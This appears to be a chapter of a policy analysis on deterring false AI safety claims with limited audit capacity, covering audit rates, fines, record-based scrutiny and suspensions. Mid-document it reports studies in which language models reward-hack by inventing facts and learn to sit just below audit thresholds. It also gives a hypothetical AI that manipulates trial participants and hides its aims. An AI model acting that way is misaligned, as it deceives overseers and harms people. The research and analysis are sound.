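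In the basic loan contract, the lender always inspects a borrower who does not repay in full. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) instead considers random inspections. A tax collector who does not know how rich people are demands a payment based on what they report, then audits some of them at random. The collector can use only money as an incentive and may never pay anyone more than it has taken from them. In the most efficient schemes, people who report more wealth pay more and are audited less often, and rebates are paid after an audit. Models of taxation and insurance from the same period also find that, under very general conditions, it is best to audit some reports at random and to reward people whose reports prove true.

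The falling audit rate also applies to AI. Taxpayers don't gain by overstating their income, so tax collectors concentrate on people who report low incomes. Similarly, a developer rarely gains by inventing a weakness in its own model. If 40 of the 200 claims admit a weakness, the regulator can skip them and sample the other 160, which cuts the workload from 2,000 hours to 1,600.

Rewards for honesty are less promising. Suppose the regulator pays a developer $20 million whenever a check finds a claim to be true. A developer caught lying would lose the reward as well as the fine, a total of $120 million, so 42 checks would be enough instead of 50. But the regulator would pay out $840 million a year to avoid eight checks. If it recovered the money through a fee on all developers, the reward would in effect return the developer's own deposit.

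A regulator may not have enough experts to audit at even the minimum rate. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study how to divide a resource among many people when only a few can be audited. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to how much people receive, so that they gain less by misreporting. In the running example, a regulator with capacity for 25 checks can deter gains of up to $10 million. It could stay within that capacity by limiting what any single safety claim allows a developer to do, so that the developer gains less from a false one.

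### When the regulator cannot commit

The formulas so far assume that the regulator picks an audit rate and keeps to it. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that this misreads enforcement. Carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain, but police respond to how many people speed. Tsebelis calls the mistake of treating police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", after the castaway who believed he was alone on his island.

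The inspection game describes this situation. Developers prefer to lie when nobody checks and to tell the truth when somebody does. The regulator prefers to check when developers lie and to save its money when they are honest. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because one side always wants to change. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, at a rate that makes the other indifferent between its two options.

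Suppose that a check costs the regulator $20,000 and that the regulator values catching a false claim at $1 million. If 2.5 per cent of claims are false, a check has a 2 per cent chance of catching one, so its expected value equals its cost. If fewer claims are false, the regulator audits less and developers start lying again. If more are false, it audits more and they stop. Developers are indifferent between lying and honesty when the regulator audits 25 per cent of claims. The equilibrium therefore has the same audit rate as the formula, but five of the 200 claims are false.

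If the cap doubles to $200 million, the regulator needs to audit only 12.5 per cent of claims to keep developers indifferent, so its workload halves. The share of false claims stays at 2.5 per cent, because it depends on the regulator's costs and rewards. Tsebelis proves the general result that a larger penalty reduces the frequency of enforcement but leaves the frequency of violations unchanged. Paying people more for obeying the law has the same effect, so a subsidy for honest safety testing would also reduce inspections without reducing false claims. To reduce false claims, the regulator in the example would have to make checks cheaper or value catches more highly. If each catch were worth $5 million to it, only 0.5 per cent of claims would be false.

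The result depends on Tsebelis's assumption that a violator who is inspected ends up worse off than someone who complied. A low cap can make this assumption false. In the running example, it fails when the gain exceeds $80 million. With a gain of $90 million, developers lie on every claim, and the regulator checks every claim because each check is likely to succeed. Raising the cap to $150 million would bring false claims down from 100 per cent to 2.5 per cent. A larger penalty therefore matters a great deal until it is large enough for checks to deter. Beyond that point, if the regulator cannot commit, a further increase only reduces the expert hours spent on checks.

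### Replies to Tsebelis

If an authority announces its audit probabilities in advance and keeps to them, the ordinary result returns. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) show that a larger penalty or a cheaper audit can then only help the authority, even if the people it audits settle on the outcome that is worst for it whenever several are possible. The disagreement with Tsebelis is therefore about whether an authority will keep paying for audits that find almost nothing.

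A regulator can commit to continued audits by letting somebody else choose them. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment by handing income tax audits to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals. A government that keeps control of the audits and commits directly to the same totals does worse. A regulator could similarly give an independent audit body a contract that rewards completed checks, so that a year of honest claims would not tempt the auditors to stop. Che and colleagues found that inspectors who value the information in each check also have a reason to continue.

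Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, drop the assumption of perfect rationality and simulate citizens and inspectors who copy peers who are doing better. In a finite population, chance eventually pushes everyone into the same behaviour, so either all citizens offend or none do. High penalties make it much more likely that none do, as do penalties only slightly larger than the gain from offending. Penalties in between produce the worst results.

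This reply is weakest where inspectors are scarce, as they are in AI. In the model, when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty no longer affects the outcome. The outcome depends instead on whether offending is common enough at the start to make inspection worthwhile. If it is not, inspectors stop inspecting and everyone ends up offending. The leading developers probably do not choose their conduct by imitating a random competitor, so the simulations are only a loose guide to their behavior. Still, the simulations give little support to the idea that a heavy penalty can make up for having almost no auditors.

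Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, defends the original conclusion that penalties have no effect on violations, showing that it also holds when each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and when both have more than two options. Tsebelis notes that other models of police and public give different results, so the strict claim depends on the model. The warning that enforcers relax when violations fall is harder to dismiss.

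### Limited capacity and random review in models of AI oversight

Regulators may also lose credibility even when they are trying hard. Lukyanov models a firm that does not know whether its inspector is functioning normally or permanently short of capacity. Each period without an audit makes the firm think a shortage is more likely. After enough such periods, the firm violates the rules even if the inspector is functioning normally and making the maximum effort. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

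Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its regulator is permanently understaffed. An understaffed regulator audits it in 10 per cent of quarters and a functioning one in 50 per cent, so the developer at first puts the chance of an audit each quarter at 42 per cent. After four quarters without an audit, it puts the chance that the regulator is understaffed at 72 per cent and the chance of an audit next quarter at only 21 per cent. If it reports honestly only when the chance of an audit is at least 25 per cent, it now starts to lie.

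Guaranteeing a minimum number of audits helps even if the average stays the same. If the two rates were 20 and 47.5 per cent, the developer would again start by expecting 42 per cent, but after four quarters without an audit it would still expect 32 per cent. An audit that finds nothing also helps, because it proves that the regulator can carry one out. However, the period without audits that the theorem requires can be very long if the firm is patient, and the model assumes that one finding ends the relationship, as losing a licence would but an ordinary fine would not.

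*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to AI systems. It trains one language model, the solver, to answer questions and another, the auditor, to decide which answers need closer examination. In equilibrium, the share of honest answers depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs, and the audit rate depends only on the solver's. Penalizing the auditor for challenging good answers therefore increases the share of bad ones. If a challenge costs 2 and catching a bad answer earns 100, 2 per cent of answers are bad. An extra penalty of 10 for challenging a good answer raises that share to about 11 per cent.

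Their remedy is to keep changing both models' rewards during training. In tests on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this cut confident wrong answers by up to 52 per cent. The method relies on a designer who can set any reward for either model at any time. A regulator can change how it pays its auditors, but it cannot rewrite a statutory cap whenever developers adapt.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* models people who can fake the information a scoring system uses, and whose losses are capped by limited liability or a statute. With the loss at its maximum, deterrence requires the probability of detection to be at least the gain divided by the cap. This is the same condition as the minimum audit rate, with a·d treated as a single probability. The paper is about applicants for loans or jobs, but the condition isn't specific to them.

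A model without a cap shows how far larger payments could otherwise replace inspections. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), a client pays an AI agent for work and sometimes inspects it. If payments have no limit, the client can always do better by inspecting a little less and paying more when it does inspect, so there may be no best policy. The contracts that come close to the best possible result combine extremely rare inspections with enormous payments, and the paper dismisses them as impractical. They are the extreme case of Becker's argument that larger penalties can make up for less frequent enforcement. The paper also finds cases in which random inspection helps a client who cannot commit to an inspection rate, a less pessimistic result than that of the inspection game.

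Checks also require someone who can carry them out. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models AI vendors whose customers find it hard to switch and therefore monitor them less. A regulator that depends on evidence from these customers gives vendors too little reason to reduce harm. Independent audit rights let the regulator check vendors without relying on customers, but the paper adds that the auditors must be truly independent and the sanctions credible.

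*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* reports the most encouraging experiment with small samples, but the experiment cannot show how few audits would deter a determined liar. One GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades and another approved or rejected them, sometimes spot-checking a few of the proposer's four types of claim at random. The rate of dangerous approvals was low at every audit intensity. However, the approving agent also rejected ambiguous proposals that lacked checkable claims, and this rule may explain much of the result.

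### Does size really replace frequency?

The formula gives the same effective penalty for a $100 million fine with a 20 per cent chance as for a $1 billion fine with a 2 per cent chance. Whether people treat these as equal is an empirical question, so Durlauf and Nagin treat the probability and severity of punishment as separate aspects of policy that researchers should examine.

Benjamin Olken's field experiment, published in 2007, tested whether more frequent audits reduce missing spending in more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Olken told some villages that government auditors would certainly examine their projects, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken counted the difference from the official cost as missing money. The certain audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Inviting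 more villagers to take part in monitoring had little effect on average.

This is good evidence that audits change what officials do with public money. It does not show that more frequent audits deter better than larger penalties, because the penalties stayed the same while the audit rate rose, so the expected penalty rose too. The officials also had little means of disputing an engineer's measurement of a road, while an AI company could contest an expert's finding about a safety test much more easily.

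*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that Olken's design did not allow, but with language models instead of people. Developers often train a model with a reward model, a program that scores its answers in place of human judgement. The model learns to raise its score, partly by exploiting the scorer's weaknesses. With one scorer, for example, models learned to invent details about nonexistent studies and towns.

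The researchers then added random audits by a more reliable scorer. An audited answer received the reliable score, minus a fine that grew with how much the ordinary scorer had overrated it. They tested audit rates of 2, 5 and 20 per cent with fines of 50, 20 and 5 respectively, so the rate times the fine was always 1. Becker's theory predicts that all three combinations will deter equally if offenders care only about the average penalty.

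Frequent, mild audits improved the answers more than rare, severe ones did. Independent AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before this training 66.6 per cent of the time without audits, 67.2 per cent with rare and severe audits, and 71.4 per cent with the most frequent and mildest. Across the three audit rates, a tenfold increase in frequency raised this preference by about 4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). The rare audits halved the share of the apparent improvement that was unearned, but barely improved the answers.

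Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to noise. A rare, very large fine dominates the training step in which it occurs, so the model learns from a few extreme cases. More frequent audits also give the model more accurate scores to learn from, even without fines. To measure this second effect, the researchers tested 5 per cent audits without fines, which gained 1.4 points over no audits, about a third of the gain from 5 per cent audits with fines. They did not run this test at 20 per cent, where accurate scores make up four times as much of the training signal, so some of the advantage of frequent audits may not come from deterrence.

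The study also compared random audits with audits targeted at suspicious answers, those that the usual scorer rated much higher than a second scorer did. Per audit, the two were about equally effective. Targeted auditing became more expensive as training went on, because the scorers disagreed more often and so triggered more audits. Answers also built up slightly just below the level of disagreement that triggered an audit. This build-up was 3.6 percentage points larger than under random audits, but the confidence interval included zero. It is weak evidence that models learn to avoid predictable audits, and a reason to keep some audits random even when a regulator also selects developers for audit by their record.

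The experiment is only indirect evidence about companies. A model in training changes in response to the scores it receives, without calculating an average from the penalty schedule. Large fines cause trouble by making those scores erratic, a problem with no close counterpart in a company's legal department. The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the researchers make no causal claim about real regulators. The severe fines were also far larger than the mild ones, and a cap would have ruled them out.

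The experiment also doesn't account for expert time as a regulator would. The 20 per cent condition used ten times as many audits as the 2 per cent condition, which in the running example means 1,600 expert hours instead of 160. A regulator with few experts might reasonably accept a somewhat weaker effect for a tenth of the work. The finding is most relevant to companies that judge enforcement by experience, as the firm in Lukyanov's model does. With a very large penalty and a 2 per cent audit rate, such a company might go years without an audit and come to believe that the penalty is theoretical.

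## Fines that rise with gravity, risk and record

A regulator that cannot raise the $100 million cap can still grade fines by the gravity of the violation, the risk it created or the violator's record. Since no fine can exceed the cap, grading means reserving the full amount for the worst violations and charging less for the others. Each reduction gives up some deterrence of lesser violations in the hope of deterring the worst ones more.

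### Marginal deterrence

In 1970 the economist George Stigler pointed out that a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal thousands. Marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a lesser violation rather than a graver one, disappears if both carry the same penalty. According to *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), the overall level of penalties affects whether a company breaks a rule at all, but how far it then goes depends only on how fast the penalty rises with the violation. Raising every fine can therefore make compliance worse.

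Suppose the regulator in the running example has enough experts for only 20 checks a year. It audits 10 per cent of claims and has an 8 per cent chance of catching any false one. A developer can exaggerate a test result and gain $12 million, or invent the result and gain $18 million. If both lies carry a $100 million fine, the expected penalty is $8 million either way, so exaggerating nets $4 million on average and inventing nets $10 million. If the regulator cuts the fine for exaggerating to $20 million, exaggerating nets $10.4 million and the developer prefers it to inventing.

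With the discount, a developer that would gain only $5 million by exaggerating now lies, whereas it stayed honest under the flat fine. With 50 checks a year instead of 20, the flat fine would deter both lies and the regulator would have no reason to offer a discount. Grading fines by gravity is therefore most useful to a regulator with too few experts to deter everything. If the regulator can tell in advance which claims matter most, such as those about biological weapons, it does better to keep every fine at the cap and check those claims more often.

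Marginal deterrence also matters for reporting accidents. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a company whose pollution equipment fails can report and repair the failure or hide it. If the fine for the failure is too high, no company reports and more equipment stays broken. California's law requires large AI developers to report safety incidents. If the state discovered one hidden incident in five and could fine the developer at most $1 million for it, a developer would report only if the fine for a reported incident were below $200,000.

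Heavy fines also give companies a reason to contest them. Heyes surveys models in which a company can spend money contesting a penalty. In one of them, a higher fine can increase illegal dumping because the company fights harder. William Reilly, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that opponents contested four out of five of his decisions in court. An AI developer would fight hardest over the top tier of fines, and the regulator's experts would spend part of their time testifying.

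### Lower penalties for companies that investigate

Fines can also depend on how much a company knew when it went ahead. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) models a company with a product that may be dangerous. The company starts with a private estimate of the risk, pays for research that gradually reveals the truth, and then launches or abandons the product. The regulator can penalize the company only if a launched product causes harm, and the penalty is capped below the cost of that harm.

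Suppose a launch would bring the company $50 million and society $100 million, any harm would amount to $1 billion, and the company's liability is capped at $100 million. Leaving aside the option of further research, the company would rather launch than abandon the product if the chance of harm is below 50 per cent. The launch would benefit society on average only if that chance is below 10 per cent.

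Poggi and Strulovici prove that with a flat penalty at the cap, the company always launches on weaker evidence of safety than is best for society. Let p be the chance of harm. In millions of dollars, launching is worth

- u = 50 − 100p to the company
- v = 100 − 1,000p = 10 × (u − 40) to society.

Society's payoff is the company's payoff less $40 million, multiplied by ten. Multiplying the stakes reduces the cost of research relative to the cost of a mistake, and subtracting $40 million makes launching less attractive, so both favor further investigation. The proof requires the ratio of the harm to society's benefit to exceed the ratio of the cap to the company's profit. Here the ratios are 10 and 2, so the result holds even though society gains twice as much from the launch as the company does.

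One proposed remedy is a penalty that falls as the company's evidence of safety at launch gets stronger. A company that launches on weak evidence and causes harm pays the full $100 million. At the level of evidence the regulator wants, the penalty drops by just enough to make further research worthwhile. Companies that begin with greater doubts need a stricter target, and the schedule can have a separate step for each level of doubt. The regulator need not ask companies for their private estimates, because one published schedule works as well as a menu of individual agreements.

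The drawback is that a careful developer pays less than the cap for a disaster, so victims recover less when the penalty goes to them. The model also assumes that after an accident the regulator learns exactly how strong the company's evidence was. An AI developer might delete unfavourable test results, and experts would have to reconstruct them. Experts would do this only after accidents, so it would take fewer hours than yearly audits. But this schedule cannot deter false claims that harm nobody.

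### Near misses in place of catastrophes

The worst AI disasters might leave no solvent company to pay damages or functioning court to award them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay earlier through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. They would apply when a small harm shows that the developer had risked a much larger one that nobody could insure against.

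Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates others into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted it to do this. A more capable system might have hidden its aims until it could do far more damage, so Weil would make those responsible pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

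The proposal depends on how often such warnings occur. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $2 trillion. If it causes one warning case every ten years on average, there are 1,000 warnings for each catastrophe, and punitive damages of $2 billion per warning would cover the risk. If a warning comes only once in a thousand years, there are ten per catastrophe, and damages would have to be $200 billion each, ten times what insurers will cover for one company. Weil uses the same ratios, 1,000 and 10, to show where the method works and where it fails. With punitive damages capped at $100 million, covering the risk would take 20,000 warnings per catastrophe.

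Developers could also respond by preventing the small harms that serve as warnings instead of the catastrophes themselves. Under a formula discussed in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, reducing small harms lowers a developer's expected compensation payments but not its expected punitive damages, unless it eliminates the small harms entirely. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might eliminate warnings without doing much about the larger danger. He would give heavy weight to how closely the two are linked, so that damages are highest for harms whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Juries or experts would then have to estimate that link for disasters that have never happened.

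American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was careless would not have to pay them. No precedent exists for basing the amount on harm that did not occur. Judges could extend strict liability to advanced AI by treating it as abnormally dangerous, like blasting with dynamite, but they have no similar way to relax the rules on punitive damages for AI alone. Weil concedes that both changes are a lot to ask of judges and thinks legislatures are more likely to make them. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the compensation are constitutional. If the trial participants won $10 million, punitive damages of $2 billion would be 200 times their compensation.

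Large punitive damages could also discourage developers from admitting near misses, just as heavy fines discourage companies from reporting broken equipment. The proposal therefore works best for harms that victims can discover without the developer's help.

### Harrington's two groups

New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine after a first violation, but a regulator can also use a company's record to decide how often to check it. Winston Harrington's *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) addresses why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules that the authorities barely enforced. In Connecticut, according to Heyes, officials recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221.

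In Harrington's model, the regulator divides companies into a group with clean records and a group that it watches closely. It rarely checks the clean group and punishes violators there lightly, mainly by moving them to the watched group. Companies in the watched group face frequent checks and the maximum fine for violations, but can return to the clean group if a check shows that they complied.

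In the running example, suppose the gain from a false claim has doubled to $40 million. Without using records, the regulator would have to audit half of all claims to deter false ones. Now suppose the developer renews its 200 claims every year, and the regulator keeps a separate record for each.

| | Clean group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rate | 10 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Chance of catching a false claim | 8 per cent | 24 per cent |
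| Sanction for a false claim | Warning and transfer to the watched group | $100 million fine |
| If a check finds no falsehood | Claim stays in the clean group | Claim returns to the clean group |

In the watched group, the expected fine for a false claim is $24 million, less than the $40 million gain. But a developer that makes an honest claim also has a 30 per cent chance of returning to the clean group, where it can lie at little risk. A developer that lies has only a 6 per cent chance, because it returns only if a check takes place and misses the lie.

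To find what a return is worth, take a developer that lies in the clean group and tells the truth in the watched group. Let C and W be the long-run cost of having a claim in each group, in millions of dollars. The developer gives up $40 million each year it is honest, and it values a dollar next year at 95 cents today. Then

- C = 0.95 × (0.08W + 0.92C)
- W = 40 + 0.95 × (0.30C + 0.70W).

C is about 148 and W is about 245, so returning to the clean group is worth about $97 million. Honesty raises the chance of returning by 24 percentage points, which is worth about $22 million today. Adding the expected fine brings the deterrent to $46 million, so the developer tells the truth about watched claims at an audit rate of 30 per cent instead of 50, an effect economists call leverage.

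The weakness is that the developer lies about every claim in the clean group. A developer that always told the truth would lose nothing by being watched, so the threat of a transfer adds nothing to the expected fine in the clean group. Over time, about 79 per cent of all claims are false ones in the clean group. With about 28 checks a year, the regulator gets about 42 honest claims out of 200. The same checks spread evenly would produce none, and 100 checks would make all 200 honest. Partial compliance is valuable for smoke, where every reduction helps, but it's a poor result for claims about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

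*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the mechanism with 114 students, who chose repeatedly whether to comply with a rule. In the most informative comparison, complying cost 200 experimental dollars and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. Students in the watched group violated the rule 37 per cent of the time when an inspection that found compliance gave them a 90 per cent chance of release, and 49 per cent of the time when the chance was 10 per cent. The theory, which assumes perfectly rational players, predicted 0 and 100 per cent, so the prospect of release reduced violations by far less than predicted. In the clean group, about nine in ten choices were violations, as the model implies.

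### Greenberg's third group

*Avoiding tax avoidance* (Greenberg, 1984) describes an income tax audit scheme that can make cheating as rare as the authority likes on a fixed budget. The scheme sorts taxpayers into a small group with a fairly high chance of audit, a large group with a low chance, and a third group that the authority always audits. Anyone caught cheating in the small group moves to the large one, and anyone caught cheating there moves to the third group and never leaves. Taxpayers in the large group return to the small one if an audit finds them honest.

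People in the small group cheat, but the authority soon catches them and moves them to the large group. There, the threat of permanent audits keeps them honest, and they stay for a long time because audits are rare. As a result, almost everyone is in the large group, and the third group stays empty.

With audit rates of 50 per cent in the small group and 2 per cent in the large one, about 95 per cent of the claims in the running example would be true, and the regulator would need only about nine checks a year. However, the developer would have to be very patient. Its chance of being caught in the large group is 1.6 per cent a year, and being in the third group is only slightly worse because the developer is already honest most of the time. Even with a $100 million fine for lies in the large group, the threat works only if the developer discounts future money by no more than about 0.08 per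 cent a year.

Harrington's scheme works on less patient developers, but it can still fail at a plausible discount rate. If the developer values next year's dollar at 80 cents, the deterrent in the watched group falls from $46 million to $39 million, so the developer lies in that group too. An AI company that expects competitors to overtake it within two years may discount the future at least that heavily.

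Both schemes also need reliable records. Cason and Gangadharan point out that if inspectors sometimes condemn honest people, everyone eventually ends up in Greenberg's third group, because nobody can leave it. If one check in a hundred produced a false alarm, an honest developer facing 50 checks a year would have a false alarm every two years on average. The regulator also has to know roughly what violators gain. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result may fail if companies differ and the regulator does not know their compliance costs.

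### Evidence from pollution control

The best field evidence on penalties that depend on a company's record comes from the US Clean Air Act. The EPA bases its fines on the gravity of a violation and what the plant gained from it. It also lists plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators", which face more inspections and higher fines until they have resolved every violation. For example, the EPA listed a Texas refinery after a closed valve caused a leak in 2011. The refinery then received twice the usual fine for a minor release in 2012, and left the list in 2013 after investing in pollution control.

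Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, studied 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013. They used the timing of plants' investments to estimate how costly plants find investments, inspections, fines and listing, then simulated the effects of other schedules of fines.

| Simulated policy | Plants on the high-priority list | Plants inspected per quarter | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter |
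|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | 1.4 per cent | 9.4 per cent | $320 | $1.53 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same total fines | 30.8 per cent | 20.5 per cent | $320 | $4.04 million |
| Equal fines for all violators, same pollution | 2.8 per cent | 9.9 per cent | $1,980 | $1.53 million |
| Double fines for listed plants | 1.0 per cent | 9.3 per cent | $360 | $1.48 million |

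Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher for the same total fines. Inspections would also more than double, because many more plants would remain on the list. Doubling the top fines would reduce damage by only about 3 per cent.

These figures come from a model, not an experiment, and some are imprecise, such as the 30.8 per cent, which has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Blundell and colleagues also could not test different inspection policies. The results are hard to apply to AI mainly because violations in the model occur by chance, and plants choose only whether to invest in fixing them. The study is therefore good evidence that escalation makes violators repair problems sooner, but it provides little evidence about whether escalation prevents deliberate lies by companies with clean records.

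Evidence from India supports aiming inspections at likely violators. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants, and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose itself. An earlier version of the study estimated that the regulator reserved most of its costly sanctions for extreme polluters, so a random visit posed little threat to an ordinary violator.

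When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Using a model fitted to their experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though the regulator had poor information.

The finding weakens the case for random audits but does not overturn it, because random checks deter when any violation they find leads to a large enough penalty, and in Gujarat most violations did not. A regulator of AI developers could target some of its checks using past lies and reported incidents, and choose the rest at random.

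### A handful of developers

Basing penalties on a developer's record is better suited to making frontier developers fix known failures than to stopping them from making false claims. A developer with a clean record may do the most harm with its first lie, which Harrington's scheme deters least.

It would help if being in the watched group were itself costly. Suppose the regulator fines every caught lie $100 million and puts the whole company on a public list. Being listed costs the company $150 million a year in delayed launches and lost customers, and it has a 30 per cent chance of coming off the list each year. Being caught would then cost about $525 million, so even at a 10 per cent audit rate, the expected cost of one lie would be $42 million, enough to deter a $40 million gain. Blundell and colleagues cite research suggesting that a published EPA watch list raised plants' costs by attracting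 the attention of local politicians and environmental groups.

However, a company goes on the list only once, no matter how many lies the regulator finds. Twenty false claims would gain the developer $800 million against an expected cost of about $505 million, so a developer willing to lie has reason to lie often, and marginal deterrence fails here too. Keeping a separate record for each claim would avoid this problem, but the developer would no longer face the cost of a company-wide listing. Companies can also protect their records by moving risky work into subsidiaries. Heyes reports that some American companies have done this to protect their assets. The regulator would need to count a subsidiary's violations on its parent's record.

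Having few developers also makes the regulator's workload vary more from year to year. Suppose five developers each make 200 claims a year, and the regulator audits 30 per cent of claims from listed companies and 10 per cent from the others. It needs 4,000 expert hours if none of the five is listed and 12,000 if all are. Among thousands of factories, such changes would largely average out, but five AI developers may adopt the same bad practice at the same time. A regulator staffed for the average year could not then carry out all the audits it had threatened.

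A regulator can use one of a developer's many claims as leverage over another, which Heyes and Rickman call "regulatory dealing". Suppose a developer would gain $90 million from each of two false claims, more than any audit rate can deter under the cap. Even if the regulator checks both every time, lying about both earns the developer $20 million on average after fines. The regulator could instead promise to overlook a lie about the minor claim if the developer tells the truth about the important one. The developer would accept, because it would then earn $90 million. But the regulator has to know roughly what the developer gains, because a developer that stood to gain only $50 million from each lie would have been honest about both without a deal.

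Both leverage and deals work only if the regulator is willing to let some known violations go unpunished. Heyes warns that private lawsuits can undermine this by punishing companies that the regulator has deliberately spared. Overlapping state laws on AI create a similar problem, because leniency from California's attorney general would do little for a developer that New York's could fine for the same conduct.

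## Sanctions that a money cap does not limit

Tiered fines cannot exceed the cap, but the cap limits only what a developer can be made to pay. A regulator might still order a developer to withdraw or delay a model, revoke its licence or certification, or exclude it from public contracts. It might also act against the executives personally.

### What a suspension costs

A company that cannot sell a product loses the profit the product would have made. If π is the daily profit from the product, a suspension of T days costs about

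T × π.

The statutory cap does not appear in the formula. When the developer's market doubles, π and the cost of a given suspension roughly double, while a $100 million fine stays the same.

The profit that matters here is revenue minus the costs that stop when sales stop, mainly the computing used to answer customers. It can be very different from the profit in a company's accounts. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $118 million a day. A suspension would not save OpenAI that amount, because it would still owe salaries and rent and could not recover the money it has spent on training new models.

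Nobody outside the companies knows exactly which costs would stop. The table assumes that they come to half of revenue.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Revenue per day | $109 million | $185 million |
| Assumed daily profit from sales (π) | $54 million | $92 million |
| Cost of a 30-day suspension of all sales | $1.6 billion | $2.8 billion |
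| Days of suspension that cost $100 million | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable because the companies have historically calculated revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. But on either company's figures, two days without sales would cost more than the largest fine in the running example.

Adding a suspension to the full fine changes the deterrence condition to a·d·(L + T·π) ≥ g. If a suspension costs OpenAI an assumed $54 million a day, adding a three-day suspension to the fine lets the regulator cut the audit rate from 25 to 10 per cent and the expert workload from 2,000 hours to 800. Under the cap alone, no audit rate could deter a false claim worth $90 million, but adding a seven-day suspension makes the claim unprofitable at a 25 per cent audit rate.

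A suspension also becomes a larger penalty as a developer's revenue grows. At a revenue of $50 billion, a $100 million fine cannot deter a false claim that raises annual revenue by 0.2 per cent, or $100 million. A 30-day suspension deters it at an audit rate of about 6 per cent. That rate is the same at any revenue because the gain and the sanction both rise in proportion to revenue.

The formula is approximate. The true cost would be higher if business customers who switched to a competitor during a suspension never returned. It would be lower if a regulator suspended one model rather than a whole company, which is more likely. If four-fifths of sales moved to the developer's older models, a 30-day suspension would cost OpenAI about $330 million instead of $1.6 billion. A company close to failure has little future profit to lose, so a suspension hardly threatens it.

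A regulator can decide how long to delay an unreleased model without knowing what each day is worth, whereas setting a fine requires an estimate of the developer's gain in dollars. For example, suppose a false claim would bring a launch forward by ten days, and the regulator catches one such claim in five. A delay of 50 days cancels the average gain, provided that each day is worth about the same.

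### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of how to use such drastic sanctions is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They draw enforcement as a pyramid, with each layer narrower than the one below because the regulator expects to use it less often. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence, and finally revocation. A company that starts to cooperate moves back down.

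Ayres and Braithwaite claim that the sanctions at the peak work mainly as a threat. If companies believe that the regulator can and will climb to the top, most will settle matters at the bottom, where enforcement takes few resources. They describe the ideal regulator as a "benign big gun". The phrase comes from earlier research by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky on Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers, such as closing a bank, and almost never used them. This gives the claim some support, but agencies that supervise a few respectable banks might have had little trouble with weaker powers too.

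The argument for the pyramid also depends on managers' motives. Some managers obey because they think it is right, and treating them as criminals from the start can make them resentful. Others obey only when it is in their interest. The regulator cannot tell them apart in advance, so it begins with trust and escalates against those who abuse it. The calculation in the running example assumes that every developer obeys only out of self-interest, so it leaves out any goodwill the regulator could lose by starting with heavy sanctions.

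The pyramid suits AI badly in two ways. It relies on the regulator noticing when persuasion has failed, which for false safety claims takes the same scarce experts as before. It also relies on there being time to escalate gradually. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator controlling potentially catastrophic risks may not be able to move up one layer at a time. If a regulator learned that a developer had hidden a model's ability to design pathogens, it would have to start near the top.

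### Whether a regulator would dare

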